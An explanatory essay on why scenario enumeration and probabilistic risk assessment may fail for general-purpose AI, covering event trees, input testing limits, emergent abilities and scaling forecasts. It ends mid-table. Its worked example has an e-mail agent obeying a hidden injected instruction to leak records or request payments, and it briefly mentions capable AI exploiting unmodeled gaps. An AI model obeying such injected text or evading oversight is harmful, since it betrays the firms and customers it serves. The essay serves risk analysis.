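# Why open-ended general-purpose AI may defeat scenario enumeration

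## What does it mean to list the harm scenarios of an AI system?

General-purpose AI means an AI model or system that can do many kinds of task, including ones its developer did not plan for. Familiar examples are the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The same model can draft letters, explain tax rules and write software. When connected to a browser or a code interpreter, it can also act as an agent, carrying out a long series of actions towards a goal. Lawmakers want to know how much large-scale harm the most advanced of these systems might do. Jackson, Raman and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the Seoul AI summit commitments all call for risk assessments from developers but leave the method largely undefined.

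Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is one candidate method for assessing AI systems. Engineers list the ways a system could fail, estimate how likely and how harmful each one is, and combine the results into a total. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) traces the method's rise to the Apollo space program, and nuclear and chemical engineers have since adopted it. According to a number of researchers, nobody can finish the list of failures for general-purpose AI, and the accidents missing from it might matter more than all the ones on it.

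### Risk as a set of triplets

The definition of risk behind this method comes from two American engineers, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. To analyze a risk, they wrote, is to answer three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it happens, how bad is it? Each row of answers is a triplet, made up of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of rows:

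R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

A scenario here is a causal sequence from a starting event to a harm, described in enough detail to assign it a probability. Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common formula "probability times consequence" because it can give a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance the same risk value. They preferred a curve showing, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much.

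PRA fills in the rows with the help of diagrams. An event tree begins with one starting event and splits at each safeguard, which either works or fails. Suppose a firm runs an AI agent that reads customers' e-mail and can look up their records. The starting event is an e-mail containing a hidden instruction to send those records to a stranger, and ten such e-mails arrive each year. A filter misses one in ten. The model obeys one in five of the instructions that get through. A human reviewer of outgoing files misses one bad transfer in four. (The figures are invented.)

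| Path through the tree | Times per year | Loss each time (dollars) | Loss per year (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter stops the e-mail | 10 × 0.9 = 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter misses it; model ignores the instruction | 10 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter misses it; model obeys; reviewer stops the transfer | 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 | 10,000 | 1,500 |
| Filter misses it; model obeys; reviewer misses it too | 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |

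The expected loss is 101,500 dollars a year, nearly all of it from a path that occurs once in twenty years. The tree gives two points on Kaplan and Garrick's curve. A loss of 10,000 dollars or more occurs 0.2 times a year, and a loss of 2 million dollars occurs 0.05 times a year. A full assessment draws a tree for every starting event on the list and adds up the results.

Suppose the agent misreads an ordinary request and deletes the records. The tree has no path for this scenario, so the scenario adds zero to the total, as if it were impossible.

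### Completeness uncertainty

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this worry completeness uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the risk model contains all the scenarios that matter. Its guidance on uncertainty in PRA distinguishes this from parameter uncertainty and model uncertainty. In the e-mail example, parameter uncertainty is doubt about whether the model obeys one instruction in five. Model uncertainty is doubt about the structure of the tree, for instance whether an e-mail clever enough to fool the filter is also more likely to fool the model. An earlier NRC draft of the guidance includes under completeness uncertainty both phenomena that nobody has recognized and factors that analysts know about but have no agreed method for treating. An unmodeled scenario can be of either sort. Better data on the filter would make the 101,500-dollar figure more precise, but the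 figure would still leave out the deleted records.

Kaplan and Garrick had already met this as an objection to nuclear PRA. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 report that first applied event trees to nuclear plants on a large scale, argued that the true list of accidents is infinite and any analysis is finite, so no amount of care could make the result trustworthy. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this point but did not think it was decisive, because whatever a country does instead of building reactors also carries risks, and a list of those would be just as incomplete.

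They also added a row to the table, N + 1, labeled "other", for every scenario that nobody has thought of. They argued that its frequency can be estimated like any other. None of these accidents has happened yet (otherwise it would have its own row), and Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much that clean record should change the estimate. This replaces the question "what about the things you forgot?" with a request for a number. But a triplet also needs *x*, the severity of the outcome, and years without an accident are evidence about how often the "other" row comes up, but hardly any evidence about how bad it would be. The record also comes from reactors of roughly the same design, run in roughly the same way, whereas AI developers replace their models far more often than utilities replace their reactors.

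### What makes a list impossible to finish

A scenario set is open if nobody can fully list it in advance. A set can be open for three separate reasons, and arguments about AI often shift between them.

Listing scenarios usually still works when there are too many to list one by one, because, as Kaplan and Garrick pointed out, what analysts call scenarios are really categories of scenarios. A pipe can break in endlessly many places, and the breaks can be of any size, but a reactor study needs only a few rows for them. Similarly, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) notes that a new drug could in theory fail in infinitely many ways, but that these failures are manageable in practice. For example, many drugs can injure the liver, and doctors know well what liver injury looks like and what it costs.

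Other scenarios may be missing from the list because nobody has imagined them. Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those already observed, those imagined but yet to happen, and those never imagined, and they think the last group distinguishes frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose systems) from drugs. Harder thinking can move events out of that group. This gap is easily confused with a milder one, where a scenario is on the list and only its probability, *p*, is missing. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, give the example of people tricking a general-purpose system into writing malware. Anyone could foresee this once the system could write code, but nobody could give its probability before the system's wide release.

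Finally, some harm scenarios do not exist yet. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), in its account of what testing cannot catch, raises the possibility that a model released this year might use models released next year as tools. Even an assessor with a perfect imagination would have to guess at the properties of systems that nobody has built. Wisakanto and colleagues describe a failure surface that changes over time, because developers retrain and replace models and because the system itself may find new ways to fail. The only remedy for this sort of openness is to keep redoing the list.

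Much of the dispute then depends on whether the list must contain single scenarios or scenario classes. A scenario class is a group of scenarios that share a mechanism or an outcome, so that one estimate or one safeguard can cover them all. In the example above, the attacker could hide the instruction in a web page, a calendar invitation or a code comment. These thousands of possible scenarios belong to one class, and the person checking outgoing files is a safeguard against all of them. But the class holds only if its members share what matters for the estimate or safeguard. If the agent can also leak records through the wording of its web searches, no file reaches the reviewer, and the one-in-four figure is wrong for that scenario. A new prompt or hiding place therefore does little to weaken the case for enumeration, but a steady supply of new classes would weaken it.

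### The argument

Laid out in premises, the case against enumeration runs as follows.

1. People can give a general-purpose AI system any text, image or file, so no test and no list covers every situation it will meet.
2. Users find uses that the developer never planned, researchers discover abilities in models already on the market, and new models bring further abilities.
3. Developers and users practice composition: they join models to tools, ordinary software and other agents, and the larger system can fail in ways that no part of it fails alone.
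4. Attackers search for routes that defenders have not covered, and a capable AI system pursuing a goal of its own might do the same.
5. A risk estimate counts only the scenarios in the risk model.
6. Therefore unmodeled scenarios could outweigh everything in the estimate, whatever number the assessors produce.

Open inputs, new uses and composition show at most that the list is incomplete, not that the missing part is large. A thousand forgotten scenarios might together add little to the expected loss. Adversarial search comes closest to showing that the missing part is large, because attackers who know where defenders are looking have a reason to go elsewhere, which concentrates risk in the scenarios nobody modeled. Even so, the conclusion is only that unmodeled scenarios could dominate the risk. Showing that they do would require probability calculations that the premises don't supply.

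Few people hold the argument at full strength, which is that most of the risk lies in scenarios missing from the list. Shevlane and colleagues, a group of 21 researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, accept most of the premises but don't go that far. They say it is impossible to anticipate fully, before release, how a model will behave in a complex environment, since users may find new applications or new ways of prompting it. Under the heading "unknown threat models", they add that it is difficult to foresee every plausible pathway to extreme harm, especially with highly capable models that could find creative strategies of their own. Their example of a hidden ability comes from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it markedly better at some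 tasks. They still recommend improving the list. They name nine dangerous capabilities to test for, say that the nine are not exhaustive, and want developers to release models gradually and continue testing afterwards.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, sounds harsher. Writing for the security firm Trail of Bits, she calls the risk evaluation of general models "intractable" because they have so many applications and hence so many risks. She attributes this to the lack of a defined operating domain, a notion she takes from automated driving. A self-driving car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow, so its makers state the conditions for which they designed it, and assessors look for hazards within those conditions. Aviation authorities likewise certify a particular aircraft design, never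 a generic flying vehicle. She therefore proposes defining the domain and assessing each intended use separately.

Khlaaf's claim is therefore that enumeration fails for a model with no fixed purpose but becomes possible once someone gives it one. This seems right for a hospital that buys a system to summarize patients' notes. The claim is less helpful for a public chatbot, where users choose the purpose after the assessment, or for a model whose weights anyone can download and adapt.

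Carpenter and colleagues make the strongest claim. They write that for frontier AI "even the relevant events cannot be fully enumerated", and that probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning when the set of outcomes is indeterminate. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes a narrower claim, close to the adversarial premise, that threat modeling will probably overlook some risks and that both malicious people and autonomous AI systems may exploit these gaps. Carpenter and colleagues still see a use for lists. They propose repeated rounds in which standing teams write detailed catastrophe scenarios and insurance underwriters then price them.

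The main reply to the argument is that many routes lead to the same few severe outcomes, so assessors can list classes of scenarios instead of individual ones. Defenders of this reply add that each severe outcome requires certain bottleneck capabilities, without which nobody can cause the harm by any route, and that a short list of these capabilities bounds the whole space of scenarios.

### Is nuclear power really different?

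Both sides tend to assume, as Jackson and colleagues write, that engineers can clearly specify and bound the ways a system fails in nuclear power and aerospace but not in frontier AI. The remark introduces a research agenda that grew out of a workshop of 22 experts and is mostly about how to make risk models for AI work better. The contrast has some basis, since a pump has a known job and a record of past failures, and the physics governing it does not change with the next software release.

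But critics complained about infinite lists of scenarios for reactors before they did for AI, and the complaint has persisted. In *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences* (2018), an address to a conference of risk analysts 37 years after the triplet paper, Garrick himself said that the criticism of quantitative risk analysis that stood out above all others was that its assessments are incomplete. He included assessments of nuclear plants, the field with the most mature methods. He cited Unit 1 at Fukushima, which lost the means of removing heat from its reactor during the 2011 tsunami because people had not fully understood how its valves would behave under degraded conditions. He also said that analysts often treat the timing and sequence of severe accidents inadequately, and that a complete study would have to cover several reactors failing together, blocked access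 to the site, and sabotage.

Garrick explained these gaps by saying that engineers know how to do more complete assessments but choose not to, mostly because the regulations don't require them. The valve logic at Fukushima was part of the plant's design, and on his account a more thorough study could have traced it. If AI assessments miss scenarios for the same reason, then more money, more time and stricter rules would fix much of the problem, and the claim that nobody can finish the list is overstated. Supporting that claim would require examples of scenarios that a diligent team with every incentive to look would still have missed.

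## Can every input to a language model be tested?

The case against enumeration begins with the claim that nobody can test a general-purpose model on every input. For a language model the arithmetic is short. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible sequences of 20 tokens is

100,000²⁰ = (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰

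Twenty tokens make about one sentence. A computer running a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10²⁷ sequences. Prompts can also be far longer, since several developers offer models with a context window (the most text a model can take in at once) of about a million tokens. The number of possible sequences of that length is a 1 followed by five million zeros.

Nearly all of these sequences are gibberish that no ordinary user would type, but leaving it out doesn't help much. Suppose, for illustration, that only ten tokens make sense at each position. That still leaves 10²⁰ sentences of 20 tokens, which the same computer would take about 3,000 years to test. For paragraphs of 100 tokens, the count is back to 10¹⁰⁰.

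Even systems much simpler than a language model have too many possible inputs to test them all. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs that each take one of ten values. The device has 10²⁰ possible settings, while most budgets cover a few hundred tests. Software engineers therefore gave up long ago on testing everything. They test a sample, or they sort inputs into groups so that one test can stand for many.

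### How far a sample can go

Suppose the model fails on an unknown share *p* of users' prompts, and testers see no failures in *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. That chance drops to 5 percent when *np* equals ln 20, or about 3. Statisticians therefore take 3/*n* as the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5 percent.

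| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this still allows, at a billion queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

A thousand rude answers a day would hardly matter. A thousand answers that help someone build a weapon would.

A random sample of three million prompts gives the same bound whether there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts or far fewer, just as a pollster needs no bigger sample for a large country than for a small one. Sampling falls short because of the volume of use. To show that users should expect no more than one failure over some period, testers need about three failure-free trials for every query in that period. For a service with a billion queries a day, a bound of one failure a year takes about a trillion failure-free trials, equal to three years of traffic.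 Statistical forecasts of rare behaviors are meant to require fewer trials, but they rely on further assumptions.

The bound also assumes that the test prompts are a fair sample of what users will send. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that engineers have no method for applying a result from one setting to another. With a general-purpose model, the setting changes whenever users find a new use for it.

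Someone then has to judge the answers. Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRAL*, tested eight language models as automatic judges on 353 safe and 353 unsafe answers. The most accurate, GPT-3.5, missed 9 percent of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 2.4 percent of the safe ones. At that rate, three million harmless everyday answers would produce more than 70,000 false alarms for people to check. Newer judges may well do better. If the misses were random, they would raise the 3/*n* bound by only about a tenth, but if a judge never recognizes some kind of harm, no number of trials will reveal that harm.

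### What aviation software taught

Engineers ran into these limits with aircraft controls. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a typical requirement, a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours, so observing one failure would take more than a million years when testing a single copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

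The method remains impractical even if testers fix bugs as they find them. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to under 0.1 percent after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this trend and calculated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and that finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

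They allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely in service but that testers can run quickly. Their formula implies that the number of tests needed is roughly the number of inputs in service divided by the tolerated probability of failure. Some uses of language models fit this exception. Suppose a hospital sends a model 100 questions a day and accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error over a year. It would need about 37 million tests, a large but not unreasonable number, since a developer can run many copies of a model at once. A public chatbot with a billion queries a day would need ten million times as many tests for the same assurance.

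Littlewood and Strigini use Bayes' theorem to reach a similar limit. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for *t* hours without a failure should give only even odds that it will run for another *t* hours without one. Anyone who wants more confidence than that needs other grounds for it. A bridge builder has such grounds, because a bridge that holds 100 tons will also hold 50. A software tester can't reason this way because software failures come from what Littlewood and Strigini call "specific, non-obvious combinations of events" rather than from too much of some identifiable stress.

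Software may be reliable even if testing cannot show this beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, though nobody could have been sure they would until they had been in service for a long time. They also describe a practical way to handle this uncertainty. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate safeguards to meet any stricter requirement.

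### Grouping the inputs

An equivalence class is a set of inputs that testers expect a program to handle the same way, so a correct result for one implies a correct result for the rest. If a railway charges half fare for children under 12, its ticket program should treat ages 5 and 9 alike, so a tester only needs to try one.

Combinatorial interaction testing looks for failures that occur only when several conditions hold at once. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a microwave oven fails only when someone sets the power to high and the timer to 20 minutes. Testing every pair of settings would catch this fault, which testing each setting separately could miss. Testers choose a number *t* and build a set of tests in which every combination of values for any *t* factors appears at least once.

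Covering every four-way combination takes far fewer tests than trying every possible input. For the device with 20 inputs, there are 4,845 ways to choose four inputs and 10,000 ways to set them, which makes 48,450,000 four-way combinations. Each test sets all 20 inputs, so it covers 4,845 of these combinations. If no two tests covered the same combination, 10,000 tests would be enough. Kuhn and colleagues estimate about 20,000 in practice, compared with 10²⁰ for testing everything.

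All this depends on failures involving few factors. Kuhn and colleagues analyzed 329 error reports from a large NASA system for scientific data and compared them with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. Most failures needed only one or two conditions, and none needed more than six. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this the interaction rule on its web page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*. It describes tests of all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", though they are not guaranteed to find every defect.

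There are reasons for caution even with ordinary software. A failure that needs ten conditions is rare, so it is the least likely to be recorded in an error database. Kuhn and colleagues cite tests of the Remote Agent, an early AI planner on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Testing all pairs of values found over 80 percent of some types of bug but only about half of others. They add that the method suits software whose variables have few distinct values and whose behavior doesn't depend on complicated sequences of events. An AI agent that works through a task over hundreds of steps meets neither requirement.

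### Prompts have no agreed factors

Testers can identify the microwave's factors from its two dials, but they have to invent the factors for a prompt. Ugarte and colleagues crossed 14 harmful topics with 6 writing styles, such as slang and role-play, and 5 persuasion techniques. A language model then wrote three prompts for each of the 420 combinations. The resulting 1,260 prompts drew nearly twice as many unsafe answers as the same number of prompts from an existing dataset, so even invented factors are useful for testing.

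Ugarte and colleagues point out that further factors, such as the language of the prompt, would multiply the combinations. Fifty languages would bring the total to 21,000, which is manageable because about 700 tests could cover every pair of values. It is harder to know whether the factors are the right ones. When the researchers let the prompt-writing model search recent news, the number of unsafe answers from Llama 2, a Meta model released in 2023, rose from 21 to 54, although the topics, styles and techniques had not changed. How recent the subject was seems to have mattered, and the grid did not include that as a factor.

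Combinatorial testing works better when the factor to vary is obvious. *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* reordered the options in multiple-choice questions and exposed many weaknesses in GPT-3.5 Turbo with relatively few tests, but real requests seldom include a list of options to reorder.

Equivalence classes also require a model to treat prompts with the same meaning the same way. Much research suggests that models don't. A review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst wordings of the same tasks for one version of Llama 2, and reports that models trained to follow instructions still do worse on unseen but valid phrasings. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) notes that even strong models can do much worse with the worst wording, which is often hard to predict.

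Part of this instability comes from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates. Under rigid scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25 to 90 percent depending on the template. When another language model judged whether each answer was correct in meaning, the standard deviation fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. Hua and colleagues conclude that modern models are more robust than researchers had believed.

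For average scores they are probably right. But they also had people check the answers to 300 questions, and on only 73 percent of these was the model right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. On the rest, at least one template changed the verdict. Hua and colleagues regard 73 percent as high, and for ranking models it may be. Somebody looking for a rare and serious failure cares about the single answers, and an average can stay put while these flip in both directions. (The questions tested knowledge and reasoning, so the share for harmful requests could be quite different.)

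Repeating a test with one prompt doesn't show how a model will respond to a similar prompt either. *When Stability Fails* (2026) used two similarly worded prompts to ask models for the top 20 genes from the same table. Depending on the model, the two lists overlapped almost completely or hardly at all, even where each prompt gave a very stable list across runs. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, which may explain some of the gap, but a tester who had tried only one of them would not have known that the other could give a different list.

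Testers can still use classes whose members sometimes differ, but they have to sample wordings within each class rather than rely on one prompt, so the 3/*n* rule applies again. Bounding the failure rate at one in a thousand for each of the 420 combinations would take 3,000 prompts per combination without a failure, or 1.26 million in all, and the result would hold only for the sort of wording that the prompt writer produces.

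Some researchers now look for better factors inside the model. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's output score into the effects of interactions among parts of the prompt. Across 50 openly available models, larger size and fine-tuning (further training on examples) reduced sensitivity to wording, mainly by making interactions among few parts more stable. This is encouraging, but more of the remaining instability may come from combinations of many words, where interaction testing is weakest. *RACC* (2026) proposes measuring test coverage by the safety concepts that prompts activate within the model, so that a prompt repeating a familiar concept adds no coverage. Good coverage of those concepts would not prove that they include every harm.

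### Many inputs, fewer harms

If a hundred rewordings of one harmful request should count as one, the number of possible inputs is a poor guide to the number of harms. For example, a pocket calculator that adds two ten-digit numbers accepts about 10²⁰ pairs, but it can't cause 10²⁰ kinds of harm.

The loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, which Kuhn and colleagues mention, is another example. The rocket flew with a higher horizontal velocity than its predecessor, Ariane 4, and its software failed to convert the resulting number. Endlessly many flight paths would have exceeded the old velocity and ended the same way, but an engineer could have covered them all by listing one hazard, "velocity too high for the software to convert."

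The hidden instruction to the e-mail agent can likewise be worded in countless ways, all of which belong to a class already on the list. Testers cannot establish how often the attack works, which is parameter uncertainty. Untestable inputs therefore give good reason to distrust the probabilities in a risk estimate, but much less reason to think that scenarios are missing from it.

The large number of possible inputs leads to many missing scenarios only if some untested inputs cause kinds of harm that aren't on the list. This can't happen with a calculator, which performs the same operation on every input, but it can with a general-purpose model, because the prompt also sets the task. Users can request a poem, a contract, or a program that deletes files, so a new prompt can be a request for a new kind of action. How often this produces a new scenario class depends on what the model can do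 and what people want from it, so it can't be determined by counting tokens.

The missing harms would also have to be frequent or severe enough to matter. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Such a fault is negligible on one machine, but across 10,000 machines it would appear about twice a year. Rare inputs likewise come up more often when a model is widely used, and people who deliberately search for bad inputs do not rely on chance. But the token arithmetic does not measure how many such faults a model has or how much harm each would do.

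## Do new capabilities and new uses keep adding scenarios?

Developers keep releasing stronger models, and users keep trying existing models on new tasks. If these changes regularly bring kinds of harm that nobody listed, even a careful scenario list will soon be out of date.

### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes a paradox in how language models improve. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. Loss falls along a smooth curve as developers increase the model's size, training data and training compute. The curve is so regular that developers can calculate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

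Particular abilities improve much less regularly as models grow. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, got three-digit additions right less than 1 percent of the time. The version with 13 billion got 8 percent right, and the one with 175 billion got 80 percent. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters did little better than guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, but the version with 280 billion scored 60 percent. When a Google model roughly doubled in size, the share of its programs that solved the assigned problem rose from 6 to 13 percent, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day. Loss is an average over everything the model might write, and three-digit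 addition is a tiny part of that.

They also argue that an ability can stay hidden until somebody types a prompt that calls for it, so developers and users may not know most of what a finished model can do.

Suppose assessors list the harms that today's model could cause and leave out those that need abilities it lacks. The developer then trains a successor, knowing its loss in advance but not its abilities. The successor can cause a harm that the earlier model couldn't, so the list is now incomplete, and nobody could have known beforehand what to add. Ganguli and colleagues think predictable loss makes this problem worse because it makes large models a safer investment, which speeds up their development.

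### The dispute over emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls these jumps emergent abilities. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper plots published test scores from five model families against training compute, measured in FLOPs (arithmetic operations). On eight tests, scores stayed near the level of guessing up to some scale and then rose well above that level. The scale varied between families. Arithmetic appeared at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs in GPT-3 but only at 10²³ in Google's LaMDA.

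One of the eight tests also shows how experts can misread a failure. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings. GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be the cause and proposed a different design. Google's PaLM, which kept the same general design, later passed the test at 540 billion parameters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come mostly from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, and the answer has *L* tokens. If errors are independent, the chance of a completely correct answer is

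accuracy ≈ pᴸ

while the expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). For a five-token answer the two measures look like this:

| Chance that each token is right | Expected wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 59% |

The middle column falls in equal steps. The score in the last column barely changes at first, then rises sharply. The first model would probably score zero on a test with 100 questions.

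Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jump became a steady improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics showed any emergence. Two metrics that give no partial credit accounted for over 92 percent of the abilities that researchers had labeled emergent.

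Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved at scales where scores were still flat, but they noted that this did not predict where the jump would come. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, add that counting wrong tokens may be a poor measure of arithmetic, since a model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. They also cite work by Du and colleagues in which jumps on two exams persisted under scoring that tracks the model's confidence in the right answer.

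Later experiments suggest that whether a model learns a task depends partly on luck. Training starts from random values, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many copies of small models that differed only in these values. Near the critical size, some copies learned the task and the rest failed. Berti and colleagues explain that the share of successful copies rises smoothly with size, but anyone who trains only one model at each size may see a sudden jump.

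The strict score is often the right one for a risk assessor. A program for breaking into a server usually fails if one important line is wrong, so harm can jump even when the underlying skill improves steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues' result offers a warning sign, because the chance of getting each token right rises well before the chance of getting everything right. Someone who measures per-token accuracy may therefore see the jump coming.

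### How far ahead can researchers predict an ability?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that task scores followed a simple linear law in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

Results have improved since then. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predict accuracy *Q* directly from training compute *C*, using the formula

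−log Q = A / C^α

where *A* and α are constants fitted separately for each test. They fitted the formula to smaller models and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across 12 tests the average error was 2 percentage points, though it reached 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. But they fitted the formula only to models that already scored at least 5 points above chance, which leaves out the period before an ability appears.

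That is the period van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, try to cover. A small model that scores zero on a hard test reveals nothing about its progress, so they make the test easier by degrees. They show the model part of a worked solution, or they let a stronger model influence its choice of words. Even weak models then score above zero, and more help raises the score in much the same way as more compute does. In its simplest form, their law is

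accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

where *C* is now the logarithm of compute, *H* is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The full version allows for a floor and a ceiling. The researchers fit the constants to small models at many levels of help, then set *H* to zero to predict how a large model will do unaided.

Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, the newer method predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute to within 3 points of the true score, 25.9 percent. A standard scaling law fitted to the same small models missed by 13 points. Across several model families and three tests, the newer method had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard law. The standard law's worst failures came when it had almost no signal. From two small versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, it predicted a score near 100 percent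 on a math competition where the larger model got 12.

These forecasts are impressive, but the thousandfold one has limits that matter for risk assessment. The target model used only about a third as much compute as the largest GPT-3. The forecast also depended on averaging several training runs at most of the smaller sizes. With one run at each size, the average error over nine such forecasts rose from 3.3 points to 10.2, as one would expect if luck affects when abilities appear. Few developers will want to repeat expensive runs just to make a forecast.

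Other methods predict slightly different things. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports an average error of 2 points on 66 tests, but its method extrapolates from a model's accuracy earlier in training, so it can't be used before training starts. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the highest scores developers can reach with a given compute budget and current methods of further training. This upper estimate is probably more useful than an average to an assessor who wants to know the worst a model of some size might do.

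All these forecasts predict scores on existing tests. The hinting method also needs a correct worked solution to every problem, and van Adrichem and colleagues haven't yet tried it on agents or safety tests. Wisakanto and colleagues class sudden gains in capability as "known unknowns", gaps that assessors know they have. Forecasting can narrow those gaps by improving the probability estimate for a scenario already on the list, but it can't add a scenario nobody has thought of, because nobody would have written a test for it.

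### Uses nobody planned

New scenarios can also appear with little or no change to the model. Users may find a new purpose for it, another company may build a product on it, or someone may fine-tune it.

Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a text game in which players type what their characters do and a model continues the story. The game's makers fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players discovered that the right inputs could get the game to discuss any topic. This in effect gave them general access to GPT-3 through a product that appeared to have a single purpose.

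GPT-3 gained no new ability in this story. OpenAI had trained it on text of every kind, and the fine-tuning directed it towards fantasy without removing its other abilities. An assessor studying the game would naturally have listed the harms of a fantasy game, such as violent or sexual stories, but not a player using it to write fraudulent e-mails. OpenAI's assessors could have listed fraudulent e-mails, but vetting OpenAI's direct customers would not have covered the players of a customer's game.

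The case also weakens Khlaaf's proposal to assess each intended use separately, because a stated purpose limits the scenarios only if something enforces it. AI Dungeon had a clear domain, but players left it by typing something else.

Fine-tuning can have wider effects than the people doing it intend. Berti and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model on narrow material can cause broad misalignment, meaning harmful behavior well outside that subject. A company that fine-tunes a model for one task and tests it only on that task could miss this behavior.

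### New class or changed probability?

A surprising ability adds a scenario class only if it creates a new mechanism or a new outcome. Otherwise it changes the probability of a class already on the list. Suppose the firm whose e-mail agent can look up customers' records installs a new model that obeys two in five hidden instructions instead of one in five. The expected loss doubles, from 101,500 to 203,000 dollars a year, but the tree keeps the same branches. Now suppose the new model also writes well enough to pass for a manager, and a hidden instruction makes it ask the accounts department for a payment. This scenario needs a new tree, because no file leaves the firm for the reviewer of outgoing files to check, and the firm loses money rather than records.

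Most of the surprises described above involve changed probabilities rather than new scenarios, as does another finding by Ganguli and colleagues, that larger models produce more toxic text.

| Surprise | What it changes | Effect on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition | Nothing harmful by itself | None |
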